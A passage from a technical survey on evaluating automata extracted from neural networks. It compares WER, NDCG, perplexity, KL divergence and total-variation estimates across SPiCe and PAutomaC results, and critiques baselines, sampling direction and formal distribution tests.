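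All the test strings came from the network. WER was measured on 2,000 complete strings and NDCG on 2,000 prefixes, with $k = 5$ for SPiCe and $k = 2$ for the unbounded-history languages. The table gives WER first and then NDCG.

| SPiCe language | Query learner | Spectral | n-gram | ALERGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, artificial | 0.084, 0.987 | 0.053, 0.996 | 0.096, 0.991 | 0.353, 0.961 |
| 1, artificial | 0.093, 0.971 | 0.319, 0.909 | 0.337, 0.897 | 0.376, 0.892 |
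| 2, artificial | 0.080, 0.972 | 0.263, 0.893 | 0.278, 0.894 | 0.419, 0.844 |
| 3, artificial | 0.327, 0.928 | 0.466, 0.843 | 0.460, 0.847 | 0.679, 0.790 |
| 4, letters of English verbs | 0.301, 0.829 | 0.453, 0.727 | 0.099, 0.968 | 0.639, 0.646 |
| 6, software | 0.593, 0.644 | 0.705, 0.535 | 0.285, 0.888 | 0.687, 0.538 |
| 7, proteins | 0.626, 0.642 | 0.801, 0.472 | 0.441, 0.812 | 0.735, 0.569 |
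| 9, software | 0.503, 0.721 | 0.303, 0.877 | 0.123, 0.961 | 0.501, 0.739 |
| 10, proteins | 0.651, 0.593 | 0.845, 0.400 | 0.348, 0.845 | 0.810, 0.510 |
| 14, automaton learned from language 4 | 0.442, 0.716 | 0.531, 0.653 | 0.079, 0.977 | 0.641, 0.611 |

The query learner did best on languages 1 to 3. The SPiCe organisers generated these from a hidden number that changes by a fixed irrational step at each position, whatever symbols appear, so the last few symbols are probably little help in predicting the next one. That would explain the weak n-gram results. On language 0, the query learner's automaton comes second on WER, while the n-gram comes second on NDCG.

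On the remaining six languages, the n-gram beat the other three methods on both scores, often by a wide margin. The most surprising result was on Language 14, where the query learner's 4,999-state automaton had a WER of 0.442, against 0.079 for an n-gram that uses the last five symbols. Balle and colleagues generated this language's strings from a finite deterministic automaton, which should suit a method that extracts such automata. Weiss and colleagues say n-grams do well because, in many languages, recent symbols determine most of what follows. It is unclear how much of the query learner's shortfall came from the 5,000-prefix limit on its table and how much from its tolerance. Carrasco and colleagues conclude that learning with tolerances is not yet well understood and needs more theory.

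These n-grams are too large to be readable replacements for the networks, but they are a useful baseline. The one with the best WER on language 4 has 186,601 entries, one for each observed history of up to five symbols, which is about 37 times the number of states in the query learner's automaton. If a table of recent histories matches the network at 90% of positions, an extracted automaton with a WER of 0.301 misses a good deal of behavior that was easy to capture.

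The result reverses on the unbounded-history languages. The first cycles through nine states and the second through five, regardless of which symbols appear. The third has four states, which record whether the numbers of 0s and 1s so far are odd or even. No n-gram can represent any of these languages exactly, because the relevant information can lie arbitrarily far back. The query learner recovered the right states from each network and had a WER of 0.0 and an NDCG of 1.0 on all three languages. The spectral automata were almost as good. The n-gram was the worst of the four methods on each language, but its NDCG on the third was still 0.991.

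That figure is so high because putting 0 and 1 in the wrong order lowers NDCG very little in this language. In three of its states, 0 has probability 0.525 and 1 has 0.425, and in the fourth these are reversed. If the network learned those values, an automaton that got the order wrong after every prefix would have a WER of 1 but still have an NDCG of 0.953 with $k = 2$. The fifth Tomita language also has four states that track odd and even counts, but its probabilities are further apart, at 0.665 and 0.285. The n-gram chose the wrong symbol less often there, with a WER of 0.158 instead of 0.189, but its NDCG was lower, at 0.976 instead of 0.991.

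### Baselines and rescaling

To interpret a score, we need to compare it with the score of a trivial automaton on the same test prefixes. The simplest has one state and gives the network's average next-symbol distribution whatever the prefix. If an extracted automaton scores no better, its score is no evidence that it captures how the network uses its input.

The one-state automaton that the query learner first produced for SPiCe language 1 can serve as such a baseline. It had an NDCG of 0.891 and a WER of 0.376. In other words, the network's top choice was the same symbol at 62% of positions. If $s_0$ is the baseline's NDCG and $s$ is the automaton's, the rescaled score is

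$$\frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

The score is 0 for an automaton that does as well as the baseline, 1 for a perfect one and negative for one that does worse than the baseline. For WER, where lower is better, the equivalent is $1 - w/w_0$, where $w$ is the automaton's WER and $w_0$ is the baseline's.

| Automaton for SPiCe 1 | NDCG | Rescaled | WER | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 0.891 | 0 | 0.376 | 0 |
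| ALERGIA, 7 states | 0.892 | 0.01 | 0.376 | 0 |
| n-gram | 0.897 | 0.06 | 0.337 | 0.10 |
| Spectral | 0.909 | 0.17 | 0.319 | 0.15 |
| Query learner, 152 states | 0.971 | 0.73 | 0.093 | 0.75 |

Before rescaling, every method has an NDCG of about 0.9 or more. The rescaled scores show that only the 152-state automaton captures much of how the network's predictions depend on the prefix, and that ALERGIA's seven-state automaton is no better than one with a single state. NDCG and WER also give similar results once they share a zero point.

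Rescaling can change the order of results across languages. Weiss and colleagues do not report one-state scores for the unbounded-history languages, but if the networks learned these languages accurately, the WER of a one-state automaton can be calculated from the languages' published definitions.

| Unbounded-history language | n-gram NDCG | n-gram WER | One-state WER | Rescaled n-gram WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
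| 1 (nine-state cycle) | 0.966 | 0.129 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 2 (five-state cycle) | 0.940 | 0.120 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 3 (odd and even counts) | 0.991 | 0.189 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Relative to a one-state automaton, the n-gram is most faithful on the second language and least faithful on the third, the reverse of the order by NDCG alone. On the third language, the one-state automaton would have an NDCG of 0.989, so the n-gram's 0.991 is barely an improvement.

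The two-state automaton in the three-context example also fails this test. A single state with the network's average distribution would always rank *a* first, *b* second and the end third. This ranking is wrong only in context 3, so the single state's WER would be 0.01 and its NDCG with $k = 2$ would be 0.996, against 0.10 and 0.994 for the two-state automaton. Its mean total variation would also be lower, at 0.029 against 0.055. The extra state therefore makes the automaton worse on all three scores, which an NDCG of 0.994 alone would not show.

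An n-gram is a second, harder baseline that tests whether the automaton has found anything beyond the effect of the last few symbols. On six of the ten SPiCe languages, none of the other methods beats it, which makes their rescaled scores hard to interpret. On language 4, for example, the query learner's NDCG of 0.829 against the n-gram's 0.968 rescales to −4.3. The negative sign shows that the learner scored below the n-gram, but the size mostly reflects how close the n-gram's score is to 1. A baseline this close to 1 also magnifies rounding error. On the third unbounded-history language, the published 0.991 could be anything from 0.9905 to 0.9915, so the rescaled NDCG could be anything from about 0.11 to 0.20. When the baseline is this high, researchers need to publish more decimal places or give both scores.

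Agreement on labels needs a baseline too. Wei and colleagues score their automata by the share of test texts to which the automaton and the network give the same label. One of their networks sorts comments into toxic and non-toxic, with 90% accuracy on a set with about equal numbers of each. An automaton with zeros in its unobserved transitions gave no usable output for most comments, but still agreed with the network on 57% of them. Given its accuracy, the network must label between 40% and 60% of the comments toxic, so an automaton that always gave the network's more common label would agree on 50% to 60%. The 57% may therefore reflect no fidelity. The best automaton agreed on 94%, which is between 0.85 and 0.88 on a scale where this baseline is 0 and full agreement is 1.

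### Probability outside the top choice

WER suits a network used with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next symbol. Many people sample from networks instead, which makes the less likely symbols matter too. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, measured how much probability a test of greedy output can miss.

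Their main source network is a small GPT-2 model that reads a description of a machine part and writes a sequence of manufacturing operations. It has eight versions, trained on 1% to 70% of the 7,840 possible parts. With greedy decoding, every version trained on at least 15% of the parts produced the exact reference sequence for every test part.

For each part, Spieker and colleagues built a Markov chain whose states are prefixes, in effect a small probabilistic automaton for a single input. Starting from the empty output, they kept every next token with a probability of at least 0.5%, left its probability unchanged, and sent the remaining probability to a sink state. They cut off any path whose total probability fell below 0.0001. They then used PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, to compute the probability of reaching a complete, well-formed sequence.

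That probability averaged 0.907 for the version trained on 15% of the parts and 0.974 for the version trained on 70%, although both had perfect accuracy. The missing 0.093 and 0.026 are the total probability of the paths that the chain cut off. Some of those paths may end in valid sequences, so the missing amounts are not error rates, and the true probability of success lies between the chain's figure and 1. With much lower cut-offs on a sample of 200 parts, the missing share for the 70% version fell from 2.5% to 1.9% and then stayed there. Spieker and colleagues attribute the rest to many valid alternatives that are each very unlikely. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because the chain does not follow those alternatives to the end.

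WER would not detect the missing probability. The network has 53 tokens, so its most likely next token always has a probability of at least 1.9%, well above the 0.5% cut-off. The chain therefore keeps the network's top choice wherever it continues a prefix with a well-formed token, and a comparison of top choices there would find no disagreement.

Greedy decoding leaves out some sequences that are clearly wrong. In the version trained on only 1% of the parts, the most likely sequence that broke the rules of manufacturing order began with grinding, a finishing operation, before anything had shaped the part. This sequence had a probability of 0.0035 for that part. Greedy decoding never produces it, but it would appear three or four times in 1,000 samples, on average.

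The experiments with temperature separate ranking from probability most clearly. Raising a network's temperature above 1 flattens its next-symbol distributions, and lowering it below 1 sharpens them, but neither changes the order of the symbols. The WER between a network and the same network at another temperature is therefore always zero. Spieker and colleagues counted the test parts for which the chain guaranteed at least a 0.90 probability of a correctly ordered sequence. For the versions trained on 30% and 70% of the parts, the share was at least 97% at every temperature they tried up to 1.0, and it dropped sharply at 1.3.

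## How close are the probabilities given to whole strings?

Some uses of an automaton depend on the probabilities of complete strings. For example, someone monitoring a machine might flag a log as abnormal when its total probability is very low. Small errors at each position can multiply into a large error over a whole string.

### From next symbols to strings

Write $P_N(w)$ and $P_A(w)$ for the probabilities that the network and the automaton give to the complete string $w$. Each is a product with one factor per symbol and one for the end of the string, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

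$$\ln \frac{P_N(w)}{P_A(w)} = \sum_{i} \ln \frac{N(\sigma_i \mid u_i)}{A(\sigma_i \mid u_i)}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the prefix before the $i$-th prediction and $\sigma_i$ is what follows it, with the end of the string as the last $\sigma_i$. The KL divergence over strings is the average of the left side when the strings come from the network. To average the right side, fix a prefix $u$ and average over the next symbol, which gives the next-symbol divergence at $u$. Then average over prefixes:

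$$\mathrm{KL}(P_N \| P_A) = \sum_u P(u)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(N(u) \| A(u)\big),$$

where $P(u)$ is the probability that a string from the network begins with $u$. This is the chain rule for KL divergence. It is exact as long as the network's strings end with probability 1, and it doesn't require the errors at different positions to be independent.

In the three-context example, a string has ten predictions on average, including the prediction that it ends. If each context is as common in the network's own strings as in the test distribution, the divergence over whole strings is ten times the mean of 0.0124 nats per prediction, or 0.124 nats.

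Pinsker's inequality implies that total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ when KL is in nats, and here that bound is 0.25. The two models' probabilities for any property of a complete string, such as having more *a*s than *b*s, therefore differ by at most 0.25.

Another limit comes from adding up the total variation at each step. Both models can generate a string at once, using shared random numbers that make their choices agree as often as possible. While the strings are still identical, the chance that they separate at the next step is the total variation at that prefix. The chance that they ever separate is at most the expected sum of these distances, which is ten times 0.055, or 0.55. This limit is much weaker than Pinsker's for the same automaton.

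Both are upper limits, but a simpler pair of models shows that the true distance also grows with length. These models use only context 1, have no end symbol, and generate strings of a fixed length. At every position, the network generates *a* with probability 0.667 and the automaton generates it with probability 0.611.

| Symbols in the string | KL (nats) | True total variation | Pinsker's limit | Sum of per-step distances |
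|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0066 | 0.056 | 0.058 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.58 | above 1 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 0.93 | above 1 | above 1 |

In strings of 100 symbols, the network produces at least 64 *a*s about 75% of the time, while the automaton does so only 31% of the time. The probabilities of individual strings can differ much more. A string of 100 *a*s is about 6,000 times as probable under the network as under the automaton. A mean over positions cannot show these differences because it does not change with string length.

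### Estimating the divergence from a sample

Researchers estimate the divergence because they cannot sum it over all the strings of a neural network. The obvious method is to draw strings from the network and average the log ratio $\ln P_N(w)/P_A(w)$. (Strings drawn from the automaton would estimate the divergence in the other direction.) Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this estimate is unbiased but has high variance. It can be negative, although the true divergence never is.

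Suppose that the context at each position in the three-context example is independent of the earlier ones. The log ratio for a single string then has a mean of 0.124 nats and a standard deviation of 0.48. An average over ten strings has a standard error of 0.15, which is larger than the mean it estimates. With 2,000 strings, the standard error is 0.011, or 9% of the mean.

Amini and colleagues propose a Rao-Blackwellized estimator, named after a theorem on reducing variance by replacing random quantities with averages that can be calculated. It still draws strings from the network, but at each position it uses the exact KL divergence between the two next-symbol distributions instead of the log ratio for the sampled symbol. The chain rule guarantees the same mean. In the example, the standard deviation for one string falls from 0.48 to 0.23, so about a quarter as many strings give the same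 precision. This takes little extra computation because both models compute these distributions anyway.

Averaging over the next symbol cannot increase the variance at a single position, and it usually reduces the variance over a whole string, but there are exceptions. Suppose the automaton's errors cancel along each string so that every string the network can produce is exactly half as probable under the automaton. The plain log ratio is then $\ln 2$ for every string, so its variance is zero, while the sum of exact divergences can vary from string to string.

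For large language models, memory becomes a problem because each distribution covers tens of thousands of tokens. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models*, work on reinforcement learning, where a KL penalty keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself. They sum only the terms for the $k$ most likely tokens, and report that this closely tracks the exact Rao-Blackwellized estimate. The approximation relies on a few tokens having most of the probability. In context 1, a plain sum over only the most likely symbol would give 0.052 nats instead of 0.006, because it omits the negative term for *b*.

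### Perplexity and its ratios

Many researchers report perplexity instead of KL divergence. The perplexity of the automaton on the network's strings is

$$2^{-\sum_w P_N(w) \log_2 P_A(w)}.$$

The exponent is the network's entropy plus the KL divergence, both in bits (one nat is 1.44 bits). An automaton's perplexity on the network's strings therefore cannot be lower than the network's own. Dividing the network's perplexity by the automaton's gives $2^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, which is 1 for a perfect match and lower otherwise.

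The perplexity ratio depends heavily on whether perplexity is computed per string or per prediction. The automaton in the three-context example has a ratio of 0.88 per string and 0.99 per prediction, and the per-prediction figure is the more usual choice for language models. A ratio of 0.99 could therefore describe a good automaton or a mediocre one, depending on which the researchers computed.

Ayache and colleagues used perplexity per string in their study of the 48 PAutomaC languages. The machines that generated these languages have 6 to 73 states and alphabets of 4 to 23 symbols. The source networks used GRUs, recurrent units with simpler gating than an LSTM's. For each language, Ayache and colleagues extracted weighted automata of up to 100 states and scored them on the competition's 1,000 test strings and on 2,000 strings from the network.

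On the network's strings, the ratio compares the automaton with the network, as in the formula above. On the test strings, the true machine supplies the weights $P_N(w)$, and the ratio is the network's perplexity divided by the automaton's. This compares the accuracy of the two models and exceeds 1 whenever the automaton is closer to the true machine. The models can disagree and still have a ratio of 1 if they are equally wrong about different strings.

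Nearly every extraction succeeded by this measure. The detailed results cover 47 of the 48 languages, and the best perplexity ratio on the test strings is above 0.93 for 45 of the 47. Ayache and colleagues call the closeness of the two models remarkable. The best NDCG with $k = 5$ is below 0.8 for 12 of the 47 languages, even though ten of those 12 have perplexity ratios above 0.93. The table shows five of the 12 and one language with excellent scores on both measures.

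| PAutomaC problem | Ratio, test strings | Negative values | NDCG, test strings | Ratio, network's strings | Negative values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.368 | 24.6% | 0.792 | 0.312 | 24.6% |
| 21 | 1.047 | 37.1% | 0.542 | 0.966 | 39.9% |
| 24 | 1.000 | 0.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| 34 | 0.999 | 41.0% | 0.574 | 0.976 | 37.4% |
| 35 | 0.933 | 37.3% | 0.444 | 0.820 | 40.2% |
| 47 | 0.939 | 31.3% | 0.485 | 0.798 | 33.7% |

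The percentages are the shares of strings to which the automaton with the best ratio gave a negative value. A different automaton usually has the best NDCG, so the results for a single automaton could be worse than those in either column. On problem 35, for example, an automaton with 84 states had the best ratio on the test strings, and one with 77 states had the best NDCG.

On problem 21, the extracted automaton appears to fit the true machine better than the network does, even though the automaton gives 37.1% of the test strings a negative probability. Problem 9 has by far the worst ratio of the 47 problems, but its NDCG is much higher than those of problems 21, 34, 35 and 47.

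A large share of negative values usually goes with a poor NDCG, so this share is a better warning sign than the ratio. The share is below 16% for all but one of the 28 languages with an NDCG above 0.9.

### Why negative values cost so little

Ayache and colleagues replaced negative values with $10^{-30}$, which gives each one a log-loss of about 100 bits. This large penalty has little effect on perplexity when the string is improbable, because the formula multiplies each string's log-loss by the string's probability. If that probability is one in a million, the penalty is only 0.0001 bits.

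If every test string counted equally, the 37.3% of test strings with negative values on problem 35 would add about 37 bits to the average log-loss. The automaton's perplexity would be over 100 billion times higher, and the ratio would be practically zero.

The exact weights also depend on normalisation. PAutomaC's scoring rule rescales both sets of probabilities so that each adds up to 1 over the test strings. Ayache and colleagues say they compute perplexity as in PAutomaC, but their formula doesn't include this step. In their results, no ratio on the network's strings is above 1, which is consistent with rescaling because rescaling guarantees it. Without rescaling, an automaton could get a ratio above 1 by giving the sampled strings too much total probability.

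After rescaling, a few strings can have most of the weight. On problem 47, the true machine has a perplexity of 4.12 on its own test strings, about the same as a uniform distribution over four strings. The other 996 or so may have little effect on the score. This may also explain problem 9's poor ratio of 0.368, which corresponds to a loss of 1.44 bits. A single negative value on a string with 1.5% of the weight would be enough to cause that loss. The ratio may therefore depend more on whether a common string has a negative value than on how many strings do.

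Ayache and colleagues defend their treatment of negative values using a different dataset, of truck fuel consumption. As they increased the number of states, the share of negative values rose above 40%, but the perplexity stayed close to the best possible. They argue that the network must give the strings with negative values extremely low probabilities, because otherwise the perplexity would be enormous. Giving these strings a probability of zero is then a good approximation.

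The first part of this argument holds for problem 35. The ratio of 0.820 on the network's strings corresponds to a loss of 0.29 bits. Each negative value adds nearly 100 bits times the string's weight to this loss, so, assuming the rescaling described above, the 40.2% of strings with negative values can have at most about 0.4% of the total weight. On average, each of them has less than a hundredth of the weight of an ordinary string in the set.

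However, the network generated these strings. If Ayache and colleagues kept repeated strings, as is normal when sampling, then 40.2% estimates how often the network produces a string to which the automaton gives a negative probability. If they removed repeats, the true figure is lower, because the strings that repeat are the most likely ones. Each string may be nearly impossible by itself, but together they could be a large part of what the network generates. Treating them all as impossible would then be a poor approximation.

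In the three-context example, strings that are negligible individually still matter as a group. Suppose the network is always in context 1. No string with 30 or more predictions has a probability above 4 in 100 million, but together these strings make up 4.7% of those the network produces. If an automaton gave all of them negative values, the exact sum over all possible strings would include a penalty of 4.7 bits. A sample of 2,000 strings would contain about 94 of them, but weighting each by its probability would reduce their total penalty to less than 0.001 bits.

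Weighting each string by its probability is correct when the sum covers all strings. In a sample from the network, likely strings already appear more often, so weighting by probability counts the probability twice. If one string is 100 times as likely as another, it appears about 100 times as often and gets 100 times the weight each time, so its total weight is about 10,000 times as large. The correct estimate of the string-level divergence gives every draw the same weight.

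Equal weights would not fix the score for these automata, because its value would then depend mostly on the replacement number. Replacing each negative value with $10^{-10}$ instead of $10^{-30}$ would reduce the penalty for it from about 100 bits to 33. One alternative is to turn the automaton into a proper probabilistic model before scoring it, by setting any negative next-symbol values to a small positive number and rescaling the rest at each prefix. The chain rule then applies, but the score still depends on the small number, and it describes the repaired automaton rather than the original. When many values are negative, reporting their share directly is more informative.

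### The later study

Eyraud and Ayache (2021), in *Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach*, extended the work to 62 datasets (the 48 PAutomaC languages and 14 from SPiCe). They report WER and NDCG with $k = 5$, and don't explain why they dropped perplexity and KL divergence.

The new networks have 400 units in each recurrent layer, up from at most 120, and the tables of string probabilities have up to 3,000 rows and columns. The biggest change to the extraction was to choose the table's prefixes and suffixes from strings the network generated, whereas the earlier study drew symbols uniformly. In a comparison on the PAutomaC languages, this raised the average NDCG on the network's strings from 0.848 to 0.915 and lowered the WER from 0.336 to 0.259.

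As a baseline, Eyraud and Ayache trained n-gram models on 10 million symbols sampled from each network. The table gives the NDCG on the network's strings for the five difficult problems above.

| PAutomaC problem | Ratio, 2018 | NDCG, 2018 | NDCG, 2021 | n-gram NDCG, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.312 | 0.792 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| 21 | 0.966 | 0.542 | 0.569 | 0.885 |
| 34 | 0.976 | 0.567 | 0.482 | 0.878 |
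| 35 | 0.820 | 0.441 | 0.771 | 0.919 |
| 47 | 0.798 | 0.485 | 0.937 | 0.952 |

The improved method did well on problems 9 and 47, which had the two lowest perplexity ratios of these five in 2018. It still failed on problems 21 and 34, which had the two highest. The two studies used different networks, so they are not directly comparable, but the earlier ratios did not usefully indicate which languages would be hard for the spectral method. On problem 34, the new automaton's top choice differs from its network's at 77% of positions, compared with 40% for the n-gram.

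The singular values of a table of string probabilities show how much each additional state can reduce the squared error of the fit. In the tables Eyraud and Ayache use, a few singular values are large and the rest are close to zero, even for languages from real data. Eyraud and Ayache take this as a sign that the trained networks compute almost the same distributions as finite-state machines.

That conclusion is too strong, because unlikely strings hardly affect the squared error, however many there are. On SPiCe language 7 (proteins), only four singular values of the table are significant by Eyraud and Ayache's criterion. A four-state automaton that captured most of the network's behaviour should rank the next symbols well, but the best automaton they extracted from this network, at any size they tried, has an NDCG of only 0.346 on the network's own strings.

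## What can strings sampled from the two models show?

A researcher can draw strings from the network and score them with the automaton, or draw them from the automaton and score them with the network. The researcher can also draw strings from both and compare statistics such as string lengths or counts of short sequences, which requires no probabilities. Each approach misses errors that another would quickly reveal.

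### The direction of sampling

Suppose an automaton starts 5% of its strings with the symbol *c*, while the network starts only one in a million with it. The automaton gives every other first symbol about 95% of the network's probability, and after the first symbol the two models agree exactly. The KL divergence from network to automaton is then $\ln(1/0.95)$, or 0.051 nats per string, and the divergence from automaton to network is 0.49 nats. If the network's probability of starting with *c* were $10^{-12}$, the first divergence would stay at 0.051 and the second would rise to 1.18. If that probability were zero, the second would be infinite.

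A sample of 2,000 strings from the network has only a 0.2% chance of containing one that begins with *c*. Strings that don't begin with *c* all have the same log ratio of 0.051, which looks like a small, harmless error. In a sample of 100 strings from the automaton, about five begin with *c*, and the network gives them very low scores.

Sampling from the automaton has the opposite weakness, because it never draws strings that only the network produces. If these strings make up 5% of the network's output, and the automaton gives all other strings probabilities proportional to the network's, the divergence from automaton to network is only 0.051 nats, while the divergence from network to automaton is infinite. Both kinds of error are plausible in extracted automata. Smoothing and guessed transitions can give probability to strings that the network rarely or never produces, and cut-offs for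 rare symbols can remove strings that it does produce. It is therefore worth sampling from both models.

### Total variation from scored strings

Samples from the network can still measure the size of the leak, even though they never contain the leaked strings. Both models' probabilities sum to 1, so whatever the automaton adds to some strings it must take from others. The total variation distance between the models is

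$$\mathrm{TV}(P_N, P_A) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P_N}\left[\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{P_A(w)}{P_N(w)}\right)\right],$$

where $P_N(w)$ and $P_A(w)$ are the probabilities of the string $w$ under the network and the automaton. In the example with *c*, nearly every string from the network contributes 0.05, which is the correct distance. The sample reveals how much probability is in the wrong place but not where it went.

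Each string contributes a number between 0 and 1, so the standard error with 2,500 strings is at most 0.01, whatever the alphabet or the length of the strings. This bound does not hold for weighted automata with negative values, where a single string can contribute far more than 1.

Combining samples with probability queries goes back to work such as *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (2014). Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, apply this approach to language models that generate $n$ tokens. Their method estimates the total variation distance to within $\varepsilon$ using on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ queries for next-token distributions, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If a query returns only a sampled next token, their method needs about $n^2K/\varepsilon^2$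 queries, where $K$ is the largest number of tokens that can follow any prefix.

The probabilities can be noisy when the source network is a large language model on a shared server. Price and colleagues sent the same prefix repeatedly and got slightly different probabilities, depending on the software and on which other requests the server was processing. The measured distance between a model and an identical copy can therefore be positive. Averaging over repeated queries reduces this false distance but doesn't remove a real difference between two models. For an automaton extracted from such a network, the network's measured distance from itself is a useful baseline.

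### Why matching counts is weak evidence

Suppose a network emits an endless stream of bits in blocks of 11. The first ten bits of each block are fair coin flips, and the last is their parity, which is 1 if the number of 1s among them is odd and 0 otherwise. Any ten consecutive bits are uniformly random, even if they cross from one block into the next, because they never include a whole block. A one-state automaton that flips a fair coin at every step therefore matches all the network's 10-gram frequencies exactly. But at every eleventh position, the network gives the correct bit probability 1, while the automaton gives it 0.5. The mean KL divergence from network to automaton is $\ln 2 / 11$, or 0.063 nats per symbol.

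That average understates the difference over longer strings. In the first 110 bits, the network always satisfies all ten parity rules, while the automaton does so once in 1,024 tries. The total variation distance between their distributions over 110-bit strings is 0.999. Scoring a single string from the network under both models reveals the difference, because the network gives it 1,024 times the probability that the automaton does. Counting 10-grams would not reveal it, however many were counted.

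Counting 11-grams does reveal a small difference. Only one window in 11 lines up with a block, so 54.5% of the network's windows contain an even number of 1s, compared with 50% of the automaton's. Someone who already suspected a parity rule would need about 2,000 windows to be confident of this difference. A general test on the frequencies of all 2,048 possible windows would need roughly 31,000.

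Matching counts is even weaker evidence when the automaton is an n-gram model, because training makes it reproduce the counts of sequences up to length $n$. The n-gram models of Weiss and colleagues were still not faithful on the unbounded-history languages.

Some more elaborate tests miss the same difference. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tries to identify which language model a commercial service is running, using only the service's text. Its test concludes that two models differ if completions from different models differ at significantly more positions than completions from the same model. The paper finds this effective for common changes such as fine-tuning, watermarking and storing a model's weights at lower precision. But in the parity example, two strings agree at half their positions on average whichever model each comes from, so the test cannot distinguish the network from the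 coin.

*DiFR* (2025) describes another option, the Rank-based Uniformity Test of Zhu and colleagues, which needs probabilities from only one of the models. For each prompt, it draws one completion from the model under investigation and typically 100 from a reference model. It then finds the ranks of the first model's tokens in the reference model's distribution and checks whether they look like the ranks of the reference model's own output. With the automaton as the reference, the test would work for a network that returns only text. It would still fail on the parity example, because the coin automaton assigns both bits equal probability everywhere, so its probabilities can't distinguish one string from another.

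### A comparison with GPT-2

Carrasco and colleagues compared samples from GPT-2 with samples from automata they extracted from it under constraints. In one experiment they drew 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1 from each model, one digit at a time. A chi-squared test, which compares the counts in a set of bins, gave p-values of 0.64 with ten bins and 0.49 with 20. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two distributions were the same. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave p-values of 0.86 for the numbers and 0.99 for their lengths. Carrasco and colleagues conclude that the automaton very accurately approximates the network's distribution.

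The results are evidence that the two models agree well on the coarse shape of the distribution. With samples this large, the ten-bin test has at least an 80% chance of detecting a total variation of 0.03 between the binned distributions, at the usual 5% significance level. The results are much weaker evidence about later digits. If the numbers are spread fairly evenly, errors from the third decimal digit onwards can shift the cumulative distribution by only about 0.01, while a gap must be about 0.019 to be significant in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

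Bin width affected the result of their experiment with GPT-2's numeric tokens. With ten bins, the automaton passed with a p-value of 0.76, while Outlines, a program for constraining a language model's output, failed with a p-value of $3 \times 10^{-33}$. With 20 bins, the automaton also failed, with an extremely small p-value. With ten equal bins, the test compares only the first decimal digit, while with 20 it also compares whether the second digit is below 5. Merging bins can hide a difference but can't create one, so the failure with 20 bins is more informative than the pass with ten.

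A p-value also makes a poor fidelity score because it depends on the sample size. Extracted automata are almost never identical to their source networks, so a test with a large enough sample will reject nearly all of them, including the useful ones. A better test would accept automata that are close enough to the network and reject those that are too far from it.

### Formal tests

Computer scientists call the study of such tests distribution testing. Identity testing compares samples from an unknown distribution with a known distribution, such as an automaton's, while two-sample testing uses only samples from both distributions. A tolerant test must accept when the distance between the distributions is at most $\varepsilon_1$ and reject when it is at least $\varepsilon_2$, but can do either in between. The distance is usually the sum of the absolute differences in probability, written $\|P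 - Q\|_1$, which is twice the total variation distance.

In *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) work out how many samples these tests need when there are $k$ possible outcomes. The last column applies their formulas to binary strings of length 20 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. It omits constant factors, so only the orders of magnitude matter.

| Test | Accept if distance is | Reject if distance is | Samples needed | Example |
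|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | at least $\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$ | 100,000 |
| Two-sample | 0 | at least $\varepsilon$ | the larger of $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$ and $k^{2/3}/\varepsilon^{4/3}$ | 220,000 |
| Tolerant identity | at most $\varepsilon/2$ | at least $\varepsilon$ | $k/(\varepsilon^2 \log k)$ | 7.6 million |

The tolerant test needs more samples than there are strings. The identity test needs fewer, and Canonne and colleagues show that it can still accept distances up to about the smaller of $1/\sqrt{k}$ and $\varepsilon/k^{1/4}$. In the example this limit is only 0.001, and few extracted automata are likely to be that close to their networks.

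These formulas assume a finite number of outcomes, but an automaton can usually generate strings of any length. Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar (2025), in *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages*, extend identity testing to this case. A stochastic language is a probability distribution over finite strings. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The known distribution $Q$ comes from a weighted automaton with non-negative weights. The algorithm receives it as a stochastic regular expression, which builds strings from single symbols by random choice, concatenation and repetition a random number of times.
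- The distribution $P$ is unknown, but the algorithm can draw independent samples from it.
- The length $\theta$, which the algorithm computes from the expression, is large enough that $Q$ gives strings longer than $\theta$ a total probability below $\varepsilon/3$.

With $k = |\Sigma|^{\theta+1}$, where $|\Sigma|$ is the number of symbols, the theorem states that the algorithm needs

$$\widetilde{\Theta}\left(\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{k}{\log k}\right)$$

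samples (the tilde hides logarithmic factors) and that, with probability at least 0.8, it accepts if $\|P - Q\|_1 < \varepsilon$ and rejects if $\|P - Q\|_1 \geq \varepsilon$. The assumptions fit a PDFA whose strings always end, but exclude spectral automata with negative weights.

The theorem cannot be correct as stated, because it leaves no gap between accepting and rejecting. One network can be just under $\varepsilon$ from the automaton and another just over, with the two so similar that no fixed number of samples can separate them. The description of the algorithm gives a different rejection threshold, $5\varepsilon/3$, but the acceptance guarantee still fails. The algorithm discards strings longer than $\theta$ and passes the rest to the tolerant test of Canonne and colleagues with $\varepsilon_1 = \varepsilon/3$ and $\varepsilon_2 = \varepsilon$. If the network is at a distance of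 $0.8\varepsilon$ and all the differences are in short strings, that test is not guaranteed to accept it.

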